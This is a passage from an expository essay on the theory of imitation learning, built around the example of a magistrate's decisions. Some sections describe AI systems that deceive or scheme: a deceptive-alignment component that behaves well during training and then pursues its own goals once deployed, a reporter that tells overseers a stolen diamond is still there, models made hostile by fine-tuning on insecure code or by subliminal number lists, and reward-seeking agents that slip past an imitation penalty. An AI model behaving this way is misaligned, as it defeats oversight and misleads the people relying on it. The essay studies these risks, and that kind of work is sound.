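where M is the number of rules the model could learn and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The length T doesn't appear. With a million candidate rules, scores between 0 and 1 and δ = 5%, about 14,000 recorded conversations keep the expected shortfall below 0.01, whether a conversation lasts ten steps or a thousand. If every step earns its own score, R is equal to T and the bound grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than T².

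Foster and colleagues also tested this with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using a program trained by reinforcement learning as the demonstrator. Longer tasks didn't make the imitator do worse, and in the Atari game they helped slightly. In simpler experiments on generating text, length again made little difference, though the results were less clear.

The guarantee is weaker when the demonstrator's answers vary, as with a magistrate who says yes on seventy mornings out of a hundred. The shortfall then generally falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. The data required also grows with the number of candidate rules, M. If the model could learn any rule that fits in two gigabytes, the size of the magistrate's lifetime intake, ln M would be about 12 billion, and the formula would require more than nine trillion conversations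 to guarantee a shortfall below 0.01. This is an upper bound, so the true requirement may be far smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

### When no available rule matches her

The most doubtful assumption in this result is that one of the candidate rules matches the demonstrator exactly. If the magistrate remembers a witness's remark from the first morning, but the model receives only the last few exchanges, no setting of its parameters will reproduce her answers.

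Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They compared the model's distribution of whole answers with the demonstrator's using the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two are identical. Even when the best available rule is very close to the demonstrator, ordinary training can choose one whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to the number of tokens. If the best rule has a squared distance of 0.0001 on answers of a thousand tokens, the chosen rule could have one of around 0.1.

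Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the data contain enough information to find a rule whose distance is within a constant factor of the best, whatever the length. A different statistical method would find such a rule, but nobody knows how to run it with a practical amount of computation. Any method that simply adds up a loss for each token, as language-model training does, will in some cases find a rule whose distance exceeds the best by a factor proportional to length. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, for one simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a designer can use more computation to divide the factor by any chosen constant.

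A finite dataset might therefore contain enough of the magistrate's judgement, but extracting it might take an unreasonably long time. No model is likely to match a real person exactly, so this is probably a better guide to practice than the guarantee without T. Even so, error that grows in proportion to length is much less alarming than error that grows with the square of length.

Imitation errors can grow much faster in physical movements than in text. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied actions such as turning a steering wheel, which can be wrong by any tiny amount. They found tasks in which the imitator's error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away if left alone. An error that grew by 10% at every step would be nearly 14,000 times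 larger after a hundred steps.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The learner has too little data to tell which system it is in, and copying one expert's corrections would destabilise the other's system. In a simulation of such a task, sending no control signal, or even random signals, led to smaller errors than using any of the trained imitators tested.

The exponential result applies to imitators that respond smoothly to their situation and add at most a fixed amount of random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that imitators did better when they committed to several actions at a time, or used models that can choose among quite different actions. Cloning also works if the expert's recorded behaviour is varied enough. A driver who never leaves the middle of the lane provides no examples of getting back to it. The exponential result doesn't apply directly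 to written answers, because they consist of separate tokens, but imitators of written answers still need examples of recovery.

### Checking a random sample

All these bounds assume that the tasks in training and in use come from the same source. In the Arbital article *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes a way to keep the sources the same, which he calls counterfactual oversight. The model answers every query, and a random draw then decides whether the magistrate will answer it too. Her answers become new training data, and training continues for as long as the model is in use.

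The model cannot predict which queries will be drawn, so the queries it trains on cannot differ noticeably from those it receives in use. Christiano argues that if it does well on the sample, it must also do well in use. He thinks the full procedure would be overkill for most purposes and values it mainly as evidence that changing questions and misleading patterns in the data won't make supervised learning unworkable for very powerful systems.

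Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equates the idea with another proposal, in which a question-answering system earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer. In an imitation version, the magistrate would answer the selected question without seeing the model's answer, and a program would measure how close the two answers were. The model would then gain nothing by writing an answer to influence her, but somebody would have to find a measure of closeness that the model couldn't exploit.

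The magistrate's workload depends on how many queries arrive and what share she answers. If 100,000 arrive each day and she answers one in a thousand, she has a hundred questions, which take fifty minutes at thirty seconds each. If they were all like the council's question and each took her a day, the scheme would need a hundred magistrates.

### Good on average and bad on rare queries

A random sample works well for checking average performance but is a poor way to find rare disasters. If one query in a million leads the model to do something terrible, and the model receives 100,000 queries a day, such a query would arrive about every ten days. A random sample of one query in a thousand would include one of these about every 27 years, and by then the model would have answered about a thousand of them.

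If p(q) is the probability of query q and ℓ(q) is how much harm the model does on it, average performance depends on Σ p(q)ℓ(q). A query on which the model does great harm can therefore have little effect on the average if it is rare. Safety may depend on the largest value of ℓ(q), whatever its probability.

Cohen and colleagues object that earlier theories of imitation assume a fixed limit on how bad an outcome can be. People tolerate a one-in-ten chance of some events, but they keep the chance of truly devastating ones below 1%. We should worry much more when an event's chance rises from one in a billion to 1% than when it rises from 1% to 2%, because there may be a very good reason why the first event was so unlikely. An average with a limit on badness treats the two increases as about equally serious.

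Averages are even less useful against an attacker, who can send a one-in-a-million query every time. The Good–Turing estimate, the bounds for cloning and a clean record on past samples do not apply to queries chosen this way.

### Asking before acting

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that consults the human demonstrator before acting whenever plausible models of her predict different actions. Other theories usually assume that the learner can start again after a failure. Theirs covers learners that can't, such as a driver with only one car or an assistant whose clients won't forget an insult.

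The imitator starts with a weighted set of possible models of the demonstrator. When the demonstrator acts, models that gave that action a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. The imitator then considers every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α admits more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

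For each possible action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.7 to the magistrate approving a request and 0.3 to her refusing it, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator approves with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.3 and asks her with the remaining 0.1. If one model had assigned 0.95 and 0.05 and the other 0.1 and 0.9, it would have asked her 85% of the time.

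The guarantee has three parts. Let w be the weight that the true model has at the start.

- With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model is always among those that the imitator takes seriously.
- The imitator may go on asking for ever, but less and less often. If θ is its probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most Aα⁻³(24/w + 12), where A is the number of possible actions.
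- An event that would have been extremely unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout is still unlikely when the imitator acts, as long as the true model stays among those it takes seriously. This part also requires that nobody treats an action differently because the imitator chose it.

Cohen and colleagues give a toy example of a travel agent with three fussy clients. For each restaurant recommendation, she decides on four features, such as whether it should have a Michelin star, and she wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Across the three clients, that makes 531,441 possible models of her. A client leaves if the recommendations become more than a hundred times more likely under somebody else's tastes than under their own. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator consulted her an average of about 487 times. No client left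 in any of the 20 runs.

The travel agent had to handle only about 4% of the recommendations. The proven limits are far weaker than this result. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, as in the example, and equal starting weights, the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed the number of steps. The formula for unlikely events gives a probability below 1 only for things the travel agent would never do. The theorems show that such an imitator can exist, but they don't give a usable estimate of how much of the demonstrator's time it would need.

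Cohen and colleagues mention experiments by others based on similar principles. One imitator deferred to its demonstrator when several trained models disagreed, which made it more robust. Another kept asking until its estimated error fell well below the level that prompted the first question. It asked more questions in total but interrupted the demonstrator less often, which may suit a busy person better. In all these experiments, the learner could start again.

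A real magistrate would be harder to consult than the travel agent. A fast imitator might get through a month's correspondence in an hour, so she couldn't read it all before answering. If she read only the last hundred messages, she would answer without knowing what came before them. She would also remember earlier consultations, so the imitator would need to know about those to predict her answers. And an ordinary neural network gives its designers no obvious way to find out how much the plausible models of her disagree.

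Against a hostile stranger, this imitator has an advantage over one whose makers check only a random sample. A bizarre query is likely to make the plausible models disagree, so it goes to the magistrate before any harm is done. In theory, the stranger can waste only a limited amount of the magistrate's time. However, the imitator won't call the magistrate if all the plausible models agree on a wrong answer. The theorems show that this is very unlikely if one of the models is exactly right, but Cohen and colleagues admit that in many real settings none will be. Calling the magistrate also doesn't help if the query would mislead her too.

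## Different rules that fit the same answers

Suppose the magistrate has answered a million yes-or-no questions, and another thousand remain unasked. A rule that reproduces all her recorded answers could give either answer to each of the other thousand, so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, or about 10³⁰¹, fit the record. On each unseen question, half of these rules give yes and half give no. Someone who thought them all equally likely would assign yes a probability of one half, and would predict no better after a billion recorded answers than after a million.

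Philosophers call this underdetermination. A model can do better than chance on new questions only if something besides the data favours some rules over others. The same is true of the imitator that consults the magistrate when plausible models of her disagree. If every rule that fits the record counted as plausible, it would have to ask her about every new question.

People strongly prefer some rules to others that fit the same answers. For example, nobody considers the rule that the magistrate hands in lost umbrellas until her millionth answer and steals them afterwards. Which rules a neural network tends to learn depends on its architecture, its training procedure and whatever it learned earlier, and its designers can't simply look up which ones those are.

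### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general preference for rules with short descriptions. We give each rule a starting weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program for that rule. A rule that takes 20 bits starts with about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 30. The predictor takes a weighted average of all the rules' predictions and, like the imitator that consults the magistrate, adjusts the weights after each of her answers.

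Let y be the true probability that she says yes to a question, and z the probability that the predictor gives to yes. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states Solomonoff's result that the expected total of (y − z)², over every question she is ever asked, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K

where K is now the description length of the true rule, and we ignore a constant. The proof takes five steps.

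1. The true rule is one of the rules in the average, with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. The predictor therefore gives any series of answers at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true rule gives it.
2. So the predictor's logarithmic loss on the whole series exceeds the true rule's loss by at most K ln 2.
3. The loss on a series is the sum of the losses on its answers. The expected extra losses on all the answers therefore add up to at most K ln 2.
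4. On a single answer, the expected extra loss is at least 2(y − z)². If y is 0.7 and z is 0.6, for example, the extra loss is 0.0216 and 2(y − z)² is 0.02.
5. Dividing by two gives the bound.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit twice as large, because it counts the error on both possible answers.

If the magistrate's rule takes 10,000 bits, the total squared error is at most 3,466, however many questions she answers. Over a million answers, that averages 0.0035 per answer, which means predictions are typically off by six percentage points. If she always answers the same question in the same way, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the number of wrong predictions is at most about 1.4 times the length of the program in bits, or 14,000 here. But if her rule takes 17 billion bits, as much as she took in during her life, the limit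 on the squared error is nearly six billion. This limit is no help with a million questions, because their total error couldn't exceed a million anyway.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Nobody can run this predictor. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* classifies Solomonoff's weighting as enumerable but not finitely computable. A computer can approach the right value from below by running more programs for longer, but it has no general way to tell how close it is.

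The weights also depend on the programming language, since a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. The usual reply is that predictions based on different languages converge as the data grow. The ideal predictor also can't be computed, so the usual proposal is to use a computable approximation. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that these two replies conflict, because the computable approximations do not always converge.

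The guarantee covers only the questions that somebody asks. This limit matters for AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions with a predictor like Solomonoff's. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that badly chosen starting weights can make AIXI follow any computable policy that keeps yielding at least some fixed amount of reward. AIXI learns to predict that policy's rewards correctly, but it may wrongly expect disaster from every alternative and never find out, because it never tries one.

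The guarantee also doesn't limit when the errors occur. If the predictor is certain that the magistrate will reject the trams, and she is certain to approve them, the error adds 1 to a total that may reach 3,466. The predictor could make a million good predictions, then a terrible one about the council's question, and still be well within the bound.

Real models only approximate an ideal predictor, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much worse this can make them. Imagine that a model trains on answers by many people, of whom the magistrate accounts for a fraction w. An ideal predictor soon recognises whom it is imitating, and its total squared error on her answers is at most about 1.1 log₂(1/w). If the model's average loss on a whole record exceeds the ideal by η bits, the bound becomes

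1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

If w is one in a million, the ideal predictor's total error is at most 22. For a model within a hundredth of a bit of the ideal, the limit is about 11,000.

Li and Teng show that this is not just a loose bound. Suppose only one record in a million begins with a particular series of answers, and the next 10,000 predictions after that series are replaced with coin tosses. This adds at most a hundredth of a bit to the error averaged over everybody, but all 10,000 predictions are worthless for the one person whose record begins that way. When people appear in the same proportions as in training, the average extra error is only of the order of η. If no kind of person is more than C times as common in use as in training, the error due to approximation grows at most in proportion to C. Li and Teng proved these results but did not test them on trained networks. The results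 fit the record of models like Delphi that do well on average and badly on unusual queries.

### Rules that behave well until it matters

A rule that copies the magistrate for a million answers and then reverses the next one has to specify where to switch. That generally takes about twenty extra bits, so the rule starts with about a millionth of the weight of a rule that always copies the magistrate. But Christiano argued in 2016 that a short program could have the same effect without containing an instruction to switch.

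Mark Xu set out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), using the example of predicting what somebody will type next. One program might simulate the person and her room. Another might simulate the whole universe from the beginning and pick out her typing. Solomonoff's prior gives shorter programs more weight, however long they take to run, so the second program could well have more weight than the first. A third might simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

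1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough.
2. These beings could work out that people elsewhere use Solomonoff's predictor for important decisions, and that events in their own universe serve as one of its predictions.
3. They would have a reason to produce accurate predictions for a long time, which gives their program more weight, and then a false one when it suited them.
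4. Their plan adds nothing to the program's length, because the program contains only the laws of their universe and a way of reading its output.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to choose which world and whose typing to reproduce, and that this choice takes as many bits for them as for anyone else. If they pick at random from a set of important worlds, a simpler program could pick from the same set and leave the beings out. And if the beings were part of the simplest explanation of our data, we should believe that they are behind our own experiences too. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the separate problem that beings inside a computable program cannot run an uncomputable predictor, or simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear how they could plan around one.

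These replies make the story about other universes hard to believe, but the dispute continues. Cole Wyeth, a former sceptic, partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). In the comments, one reader proposed a predictor that is limited to programs of a certain length and running time and obeys a similar bound on its mistakes. Another answered that a program with aims of its own would also predict very well on average, and could save its false predictions for the moments that mattered. The second reader is right about the mathematics, because a limit on the total error can't rule out a few well-timed errors. This is true whether or not such programs have any real weight.

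### Would a good imitator stay human-like?

Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation is safe because a system that seized control of humanity would be a terrible copy of any person. Their rebuttals cover two more disputes about rules that fit the same data.

The AI researcher David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve X" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would". If both rules fit the recorded actions, an imitator might learn the first and pursue X with inhuman thoroughness. Cohen and Hutter answer that only the second rule fits. Nobody in the data takes over the world to ensure that a chip factory opens on time, as an optimal agent might, so even very careful human work is easy to distinguish from optimal action. A rule that matched human behavior in most situations and optimal behavior in a few would be awkward to describe, and there would be no reason for a good predictor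 to favor it.

The other dispute concerns what Evan Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment in 2019. A model that only simulates a person might predict the training answers just as well as one that also contains a part with its own goals. That part would approve the simulation's output during training so that nobody changes it, then act on its goals once the model is in use. Cohen and Hutter think that training would remove such a part, because its only useful job during training is to approve the simulation's output. Since "a rock could do that", the training algorithm would put the part's parameters to better use. They also argue that nothing would lead the part to believe in a world that continues after the computation ends.

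Their point about wasted parameters is somewhat persuasive, but they say it isn't conclusive, because it depends on how engineers build the model. Their point about beliefs seems weaker for language models, which train on a lot of text about how companies train and deploy them.

The main argument also has a gap, because nobody has ever had total control over humanity and the data therefore contain no example of what a person would do with it. The magistrate's answers make it likely that she would never seek such power, but they are much weaker evidence of how she would use it. The case for safety is therefore strongest where the imitator's situation and abilities remain roughly those of a person.

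It is weaker again when imitation only restrains another system, as with the penalty that keeps language models close to a base policy. Cohen and colleagues found that this penalty can't reliably control a very capable agent if the base policy is a Bayesian imitator, which averages over the rules that fit its data. In a situation unlike any in the data, the imitator has no clear prediction of what the person would do, so it gives some probability to many things she would never do. An agent seeking reward can choose one of those and incur only a small penalty.

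### Answering with what a person would believe

An AI may have information that its trainers lack. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the cameras will show. Another part, the reporter, takes the predictor's internal numbers as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

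The reporter might learn to translate what the predictor has worked out about the diamond, or it might learn to answer with what a person watching the footage would believe. If people have labelled every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers on those cases and have the same loss. Suppose a thief then takes the diamond and props up a photograph of it in front of the camera. The translating reporter answers that the diamond has gone, while the human-simulating reporter answers that it is still there.

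Another million checkable cases wouldn't separate the translating reporter from the human-simulating one, because people's beliefs are true in the cases they can check. Adding the photograph to the training data would make the human-simulating reporter fit the data better than the translating one, because people who didn't notice the trick would label it "still there". The designers could pay investigators to examine some of the harder cases, but a reporter might then learn to simulate the investigators, and would still fail wherever a trick fooled them.

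A preference for simple rules may not help either. The translating reporter has to match the predictor's concepts to ours, which could be complicated if the two are very different. The human-simulating reporter needs a good model of what people infer from footage. That model is also complicated, but a predictor trained on observations of many people may already contain one.

Behavioural cloning trains a model to give the human answer, so a perfect clone of the magistrate would be a human simulator. That is what we want if the question is whether she would keep the umbrella. But it is a serious limitation if the model has learned from thousands of surveys that the ground under the tramway will subside, because she has never seen the surveys and a faithful imitation of her would leave out what the model learned from them.

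### Learning the prior

Christiano's proposal for this problem, learning the prior, aims to produce the answers a person would give if she could learn from all the data herself. The standard illustration is a classifier for dog breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new, unlabelled photographs are on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well: that a husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf, and that a photograph shows a husky if its bottom half is mostly white. A network may well learn the second rule, but people would find it absurd even if they had never heard of huskies.

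The scheme uses people's sense of what is absurd to choose between the rules. Let z be a set of instructions for recognising breeds.

1. People judge how plausible various sets of instructions are before seeing any labels. A model learns to imitate these judgements.
2. People also judge how likely a label is for a given photograph, assuming that z is correct. A second model learns to imitate these.
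3. A computer searches for the z with the highest score, which is log P(z) + Σ log P(label | photograph, z), summed over the labelled photographs. As the search turns up new kinds of instructions, people judge some of those too, and the models train again.
4. People receive the best instructions, z*, and use them to label a sample of the new photographs.
5. A third model trains on this sample and labels the rest.

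Suppose people give the wolf-like description a probability of one in a hundred and the white-pixel rule one in a million. Both rules explain the labels equally well, so the first remains 10,000 times more probable than the second. The third model is also trained on examples from the new set, so it never encounters an unfamiliar kind of photograph.

For dogs, it would be easier to give the workers a field guide. The scheme is meant for cases where no guide exists and the data are too large for anyone to study, and several problems remain unsolved there. Instructions in words may leave out the tacit knowledge that people use to recognise things. The instructions could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, but a note might describe a snow detector as a husky detector, and the network would fit the labelled photographs just as well. People would have to notice that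 the detector did not respond to ears or fur. They would also have to judge the plausibility of thousands of connected claims at once, although people are bad at assigning probabilities even to simple claims. Christiano hopes amplification would help by letting many copies of a person examine z together.

Learning the prior therefore still requires a preference among rules, but the preference comes from people instead of the network, which is probably better. The method then depends on a model to imitate people's judgements of how plausible the instructions are, however strange the ones the search produces. It remains a research proposal, and nobody has shown that it works on a problem that people couldn't solve more easily another way.

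### Values and mistakes

If the magistrate chose the trams after skimming the plans, we could not tell, even from a complete record of her behaviour, whether she wanted them or made a mistake. We could copy her without knowing this, but we would need to know it to build a system that serves her values better than she does, or one that has her judgement without her mistakes.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that an AI already knows what a person would do in every situation, which they call her policy, π. They describe the person by a reward function R, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. Together these must produce her policy, so p(R) = π.

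Their first theorem shows that any reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because for any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and does whatever her policy π does. An AI that doesn't know which reward function is hers can't rule out a large shortfall in reward by being cautious, because whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

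Nobody would take a planner that ignores its own values seriously, and the obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. They consider three absurd explanations of the magistrate:

- She has no values, and follows π by reflex.
- She values doing exactly what π prescribes, and is perfectly rational.
- She hates doing exactly what π prescribes, and always chooses what she likes least.

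Any explanation of her behaviour, including the correct one, lets us compute π by applying the planner to the reward function. A short program can then turn π into any of the three absurd explanations, so each of them is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. For instance, if the shortest one takes a million bits and the conversion program takes 500, no absurd explanation takes more than 1,000,500. We can't even use simplicity to tell whether she is for or against something. If we reverse both the planner and the reward function in the correct explanation, she wants the opposite of what she actually wants and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. This reversed explanation gives the same behaviour and is hardly any longer.

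Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. A sensible account of her biases would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and change their minds about it, so we can't tell from her behaviour alone which account is sensible.

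All these results assume a reasonable programming language. A language could be designed to express the correct explanation as a single symbol, but choosing that language would require already knowing the explanation.

In practice, people often agree when they judge each other's values and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone, for example that someone who regrets a purchase probably made a mistake. A language model trained on human writing will pick up many of these assumptions, because people often write about regret and error. This makes the problem less hopeless than the theorem suggests. But learning from those passages requires a further assumption, which the data can't prove, that they are sincere and roughly correct comments on human behaviour.

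### What networks infer from narrow data

Experiments can show which rules networks tend to learn. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. All of them classified about 76% of ordinary test photographs correctly, with almost no variation, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated photographs. The copies had learned different rules that the ordinary test didn't distinguish.

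That work predates modern chatbots, but language models can generalise from their data in even stranger ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them to the user. When the researchers then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were malicious or hostile to humanity. The original model gave no such answers. A version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

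Control models trained on secure code didn't become hostile, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a security class. So the insecure code alone can't explain the hostility. The 6,000 examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "be the sort of assistant that would harm its users", and the model partly learned the second.

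Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues described a harmless but equally odd case in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They trained a model to give the names for certain birds from a nineteenth-century book. It then often answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the telegraph as a recent invention. Models trained on the birds' modern names did not do this.

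Each of these rules makes some sense after the fact. A person who saw only the old bird names might also guess that they came from an old book. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues, describes a case where no reader could have guessed from the training data what the model would learn. The researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that wasn't in the right format and trained a fresh copy of the original model on about 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose owls 12% of the time, and the trained copy chose them more than 60% of the time. Numbers from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls had no such effect.

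Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. When the numbers came from a model that had become hostile after training on insecure code, nearly 10% of the new model's answers to open questions were hostile, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The rate for the controls was less than 1%.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different internal numbers. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models start from the same numbers, a small enough training step on one model's outputs cannot move the other further away from it, whatever the outputs are about. A magistrate's answers don't come from a copy of the network that learns from them, so the network shouldn't pick up any of her traits this way. But in iterated amplification, each model learns from answers that copies of an earlier model helped to write.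 A trait that one model acquired by accident could pass to the next through subanswers about tramway costs, and someone who checked every subanswer might find nothing wrong.

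## Training on answers or on the reasoning behind them

If the magistrate also recorded how she reached her answers, she could rule out many of the rules that fit her answers alone. Researchers call this written reasoning, which comes between the question and the answer, a chain of thought. A model can train on it in the usual way, by learning to predict each token of the reasoning and then the answer. A puzzle about zeros and ones shows how much training on the reasoning can help.

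### Odd or even

A model is given strings of eight digits, each a zero or a one. It has to determine whether four particular positions contain an odd or an even number of ones, without being told which four. Suppose they are the second, third, fifth and eighth. In the string 10110101, these positions hold 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is "even". Computer scientists call this a parity problem.

Training by small changes works well when a nearly correct rule scores better than a completely wrong one, but in this puzzle the two score the same. A rule that used the seventh position instead of the eighth would have three of the four positions right but give the wrong answer whenever the seventh and eighth digits differed. In random strings that happens half the time, so the rule would do no better than a coin toss. Training is then little better than a blind search. There are only 70 ways to choose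 four positions out of eight, but about 600 million to choose 16 out of 32 and about 6 × 10⁷⁵ to choose 128 out of 256.

Suppose each example also shows whether the running total is odd or even after each hidden position. For 10110101, the totals are even, odd, odd and even. Each total depends only on the one before it and a single new digit. With 256 digits, there are 128 totals and at most 256 candidates for each new digit, so the learner checks at most 32,768 possibilities. A wrong candidate fits a random example half the time. After 25 examples, the chance that even one wrong candidate still fits all of them is about one in a thousand.

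Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, tested this on strings of 8 to 256 digits using a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Their intermediate steps gave the parity of each pair of hidden digits, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, rather than running totals. The network easily learned the task for 32-digit strings with these steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training updates.

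The answers alone contain enough information to find the hidden positions. Somebody who knew that the rule was a parity could treat each labelled string as an equation and solve for the positions with a few hundred examples, even for strings of 256 digits. Wies and colleagues note that their proof of difficulty covers only training that computes the full gradient at each update. Other researchers have shown that training on random samples can learn parities from a specially designed starting point. But an ordinary network with an ordinary starting point learns very little from the answers, even though they determine the rule completely.

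### Any program, given its steps

Wies and colleagues extended their result from parities to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

1. A circuit of simple gates can compute any such function, and the number of gates is also polynomial.
2. Each training example shows the output of every gate, in order, before the final answer.
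3. Each gate depends on only a few earlier values, so a network can learn each step easily.
4. In use, the network has to rely on its own earlier steps. Its chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of its error rates on the individual steps. With 128 steps and an error rate of one in 100,000 on each, that is about 0.13%.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some of these functions whose answers no polynomial-time method can learn to predict noticeably better than chance without the steps. This is because a good cipher is also a function from inputs to outputs, and anyone who could learn it from examples could break it. The claim is stronger than the one about parities because it covers every efficient method, not just gradient training.

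Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is some dataset of worked steps from which even a linear model will learn to approximate that function. A linear model chooses each token by adding up weighted contributions from the earlier ones. Malach also trained a slightly more complex network to multiply two four-digit numbers by showing it every step of long multiplication. It got 96.9% of new products exactly right. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had scored 5.3% on the same kind of task.

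Malach infers that if any computer program could achieve general intelligence, a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn to achieve it too, given the right data. But that data would be a record of the program at work, so somebody would already need the program, or something that reasons in the same way. Malach writes that the complexity of learning "did not magically 'disappear'". Somebody has to put it into the dataset, much as somebody had to write the program on the tape of Minsky's universal machine.

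Making each step do more shortens the record but makes the steps harder to learn. In the 256-digit puzzle, if the examples show the total only after every second hidden position, the learner has to find the right pair of positions among 32,640. If they show it after every fourth, there are about 175 million possible sets of four, and after every eighth, about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of eight. People who explain their reasoning usually skip steps that seem obvious to them, which may make their explanations much harder to learn from than they look.

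### How many worked examples

Malach allowed a different rule at each step, so the amount of data needed grew with the number of steps. A language model applies the same rule at every step, and *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) works out how much this reduces the data needed. The paper measures how flexible a set of candidate rules is by its VC dimension, D, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

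Suppose reaching an answer takes T steps. If the examples show only answers, the number needed can be proportional to D × T. For some sets of rules, a learner with fewer than DT/2 examples will probably be wrong at least a quarter of the time. With D = 100 and T = 1,000, that threshold is 50,000 examples. Joshi and colleagues proved that if the examples show every step, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of T.

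In 2026 other researchers removed T altogether. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, did so at the cost of a larger constant, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found the best possible rate. When each token is a zero or a one, the number of examples needed is proportional to

(D + ln(1/δ))/ε

where ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. With D = 100, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 10,300 worked examples, ignoring constant factors, whether each has ten steps or ten thousand. The method that first reached this rate was far too slow to run. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, match it with a simple one, which trains several models on random resamples of the data and lets them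 vote on each token. For a thousand steps and the same δ, 16 models are enough.

Seeing the steps doesn't always reduce the amount of data needed. If there are only M candidate rules, Joshi and colleagues show that (2/ε)(ln M + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough with or without the steps. In that case, the steps can still make the right rule easier to find. Their most general example covers every Turing machine with a given number of states and three symbols. With seven states, a machine's table has 21 entries, which allows about 10³⁴ different tables, and the formula gives about 16,000 examples for the same ε and δ. If the examples include every step, the learner can copy each table entry when a step uses it. If they include only the final symbol, the learner may have to search through all 10³⁴ tables, and for larger machines no efficient method exists if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

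If no training example used an entry, the learner fills it in arbitrarily. This does little harm on questions like those in the training data, which rarely depend on that entry, but the council's question might depend on it.

All these guarantees assume that the demonstrator always takes the same next step in the same situation, follows a rule that the model can learn, and reveals every step. A computer program can easily meet these conditions, but a magistrate can't. Hanneke and colleagues compare the two kinds of training data to learning mathematics from a master's finished proofs, which are mostly what people publish, or by also watching the master's false starts and abandoned approaches.

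### The same questions with and without the thinking

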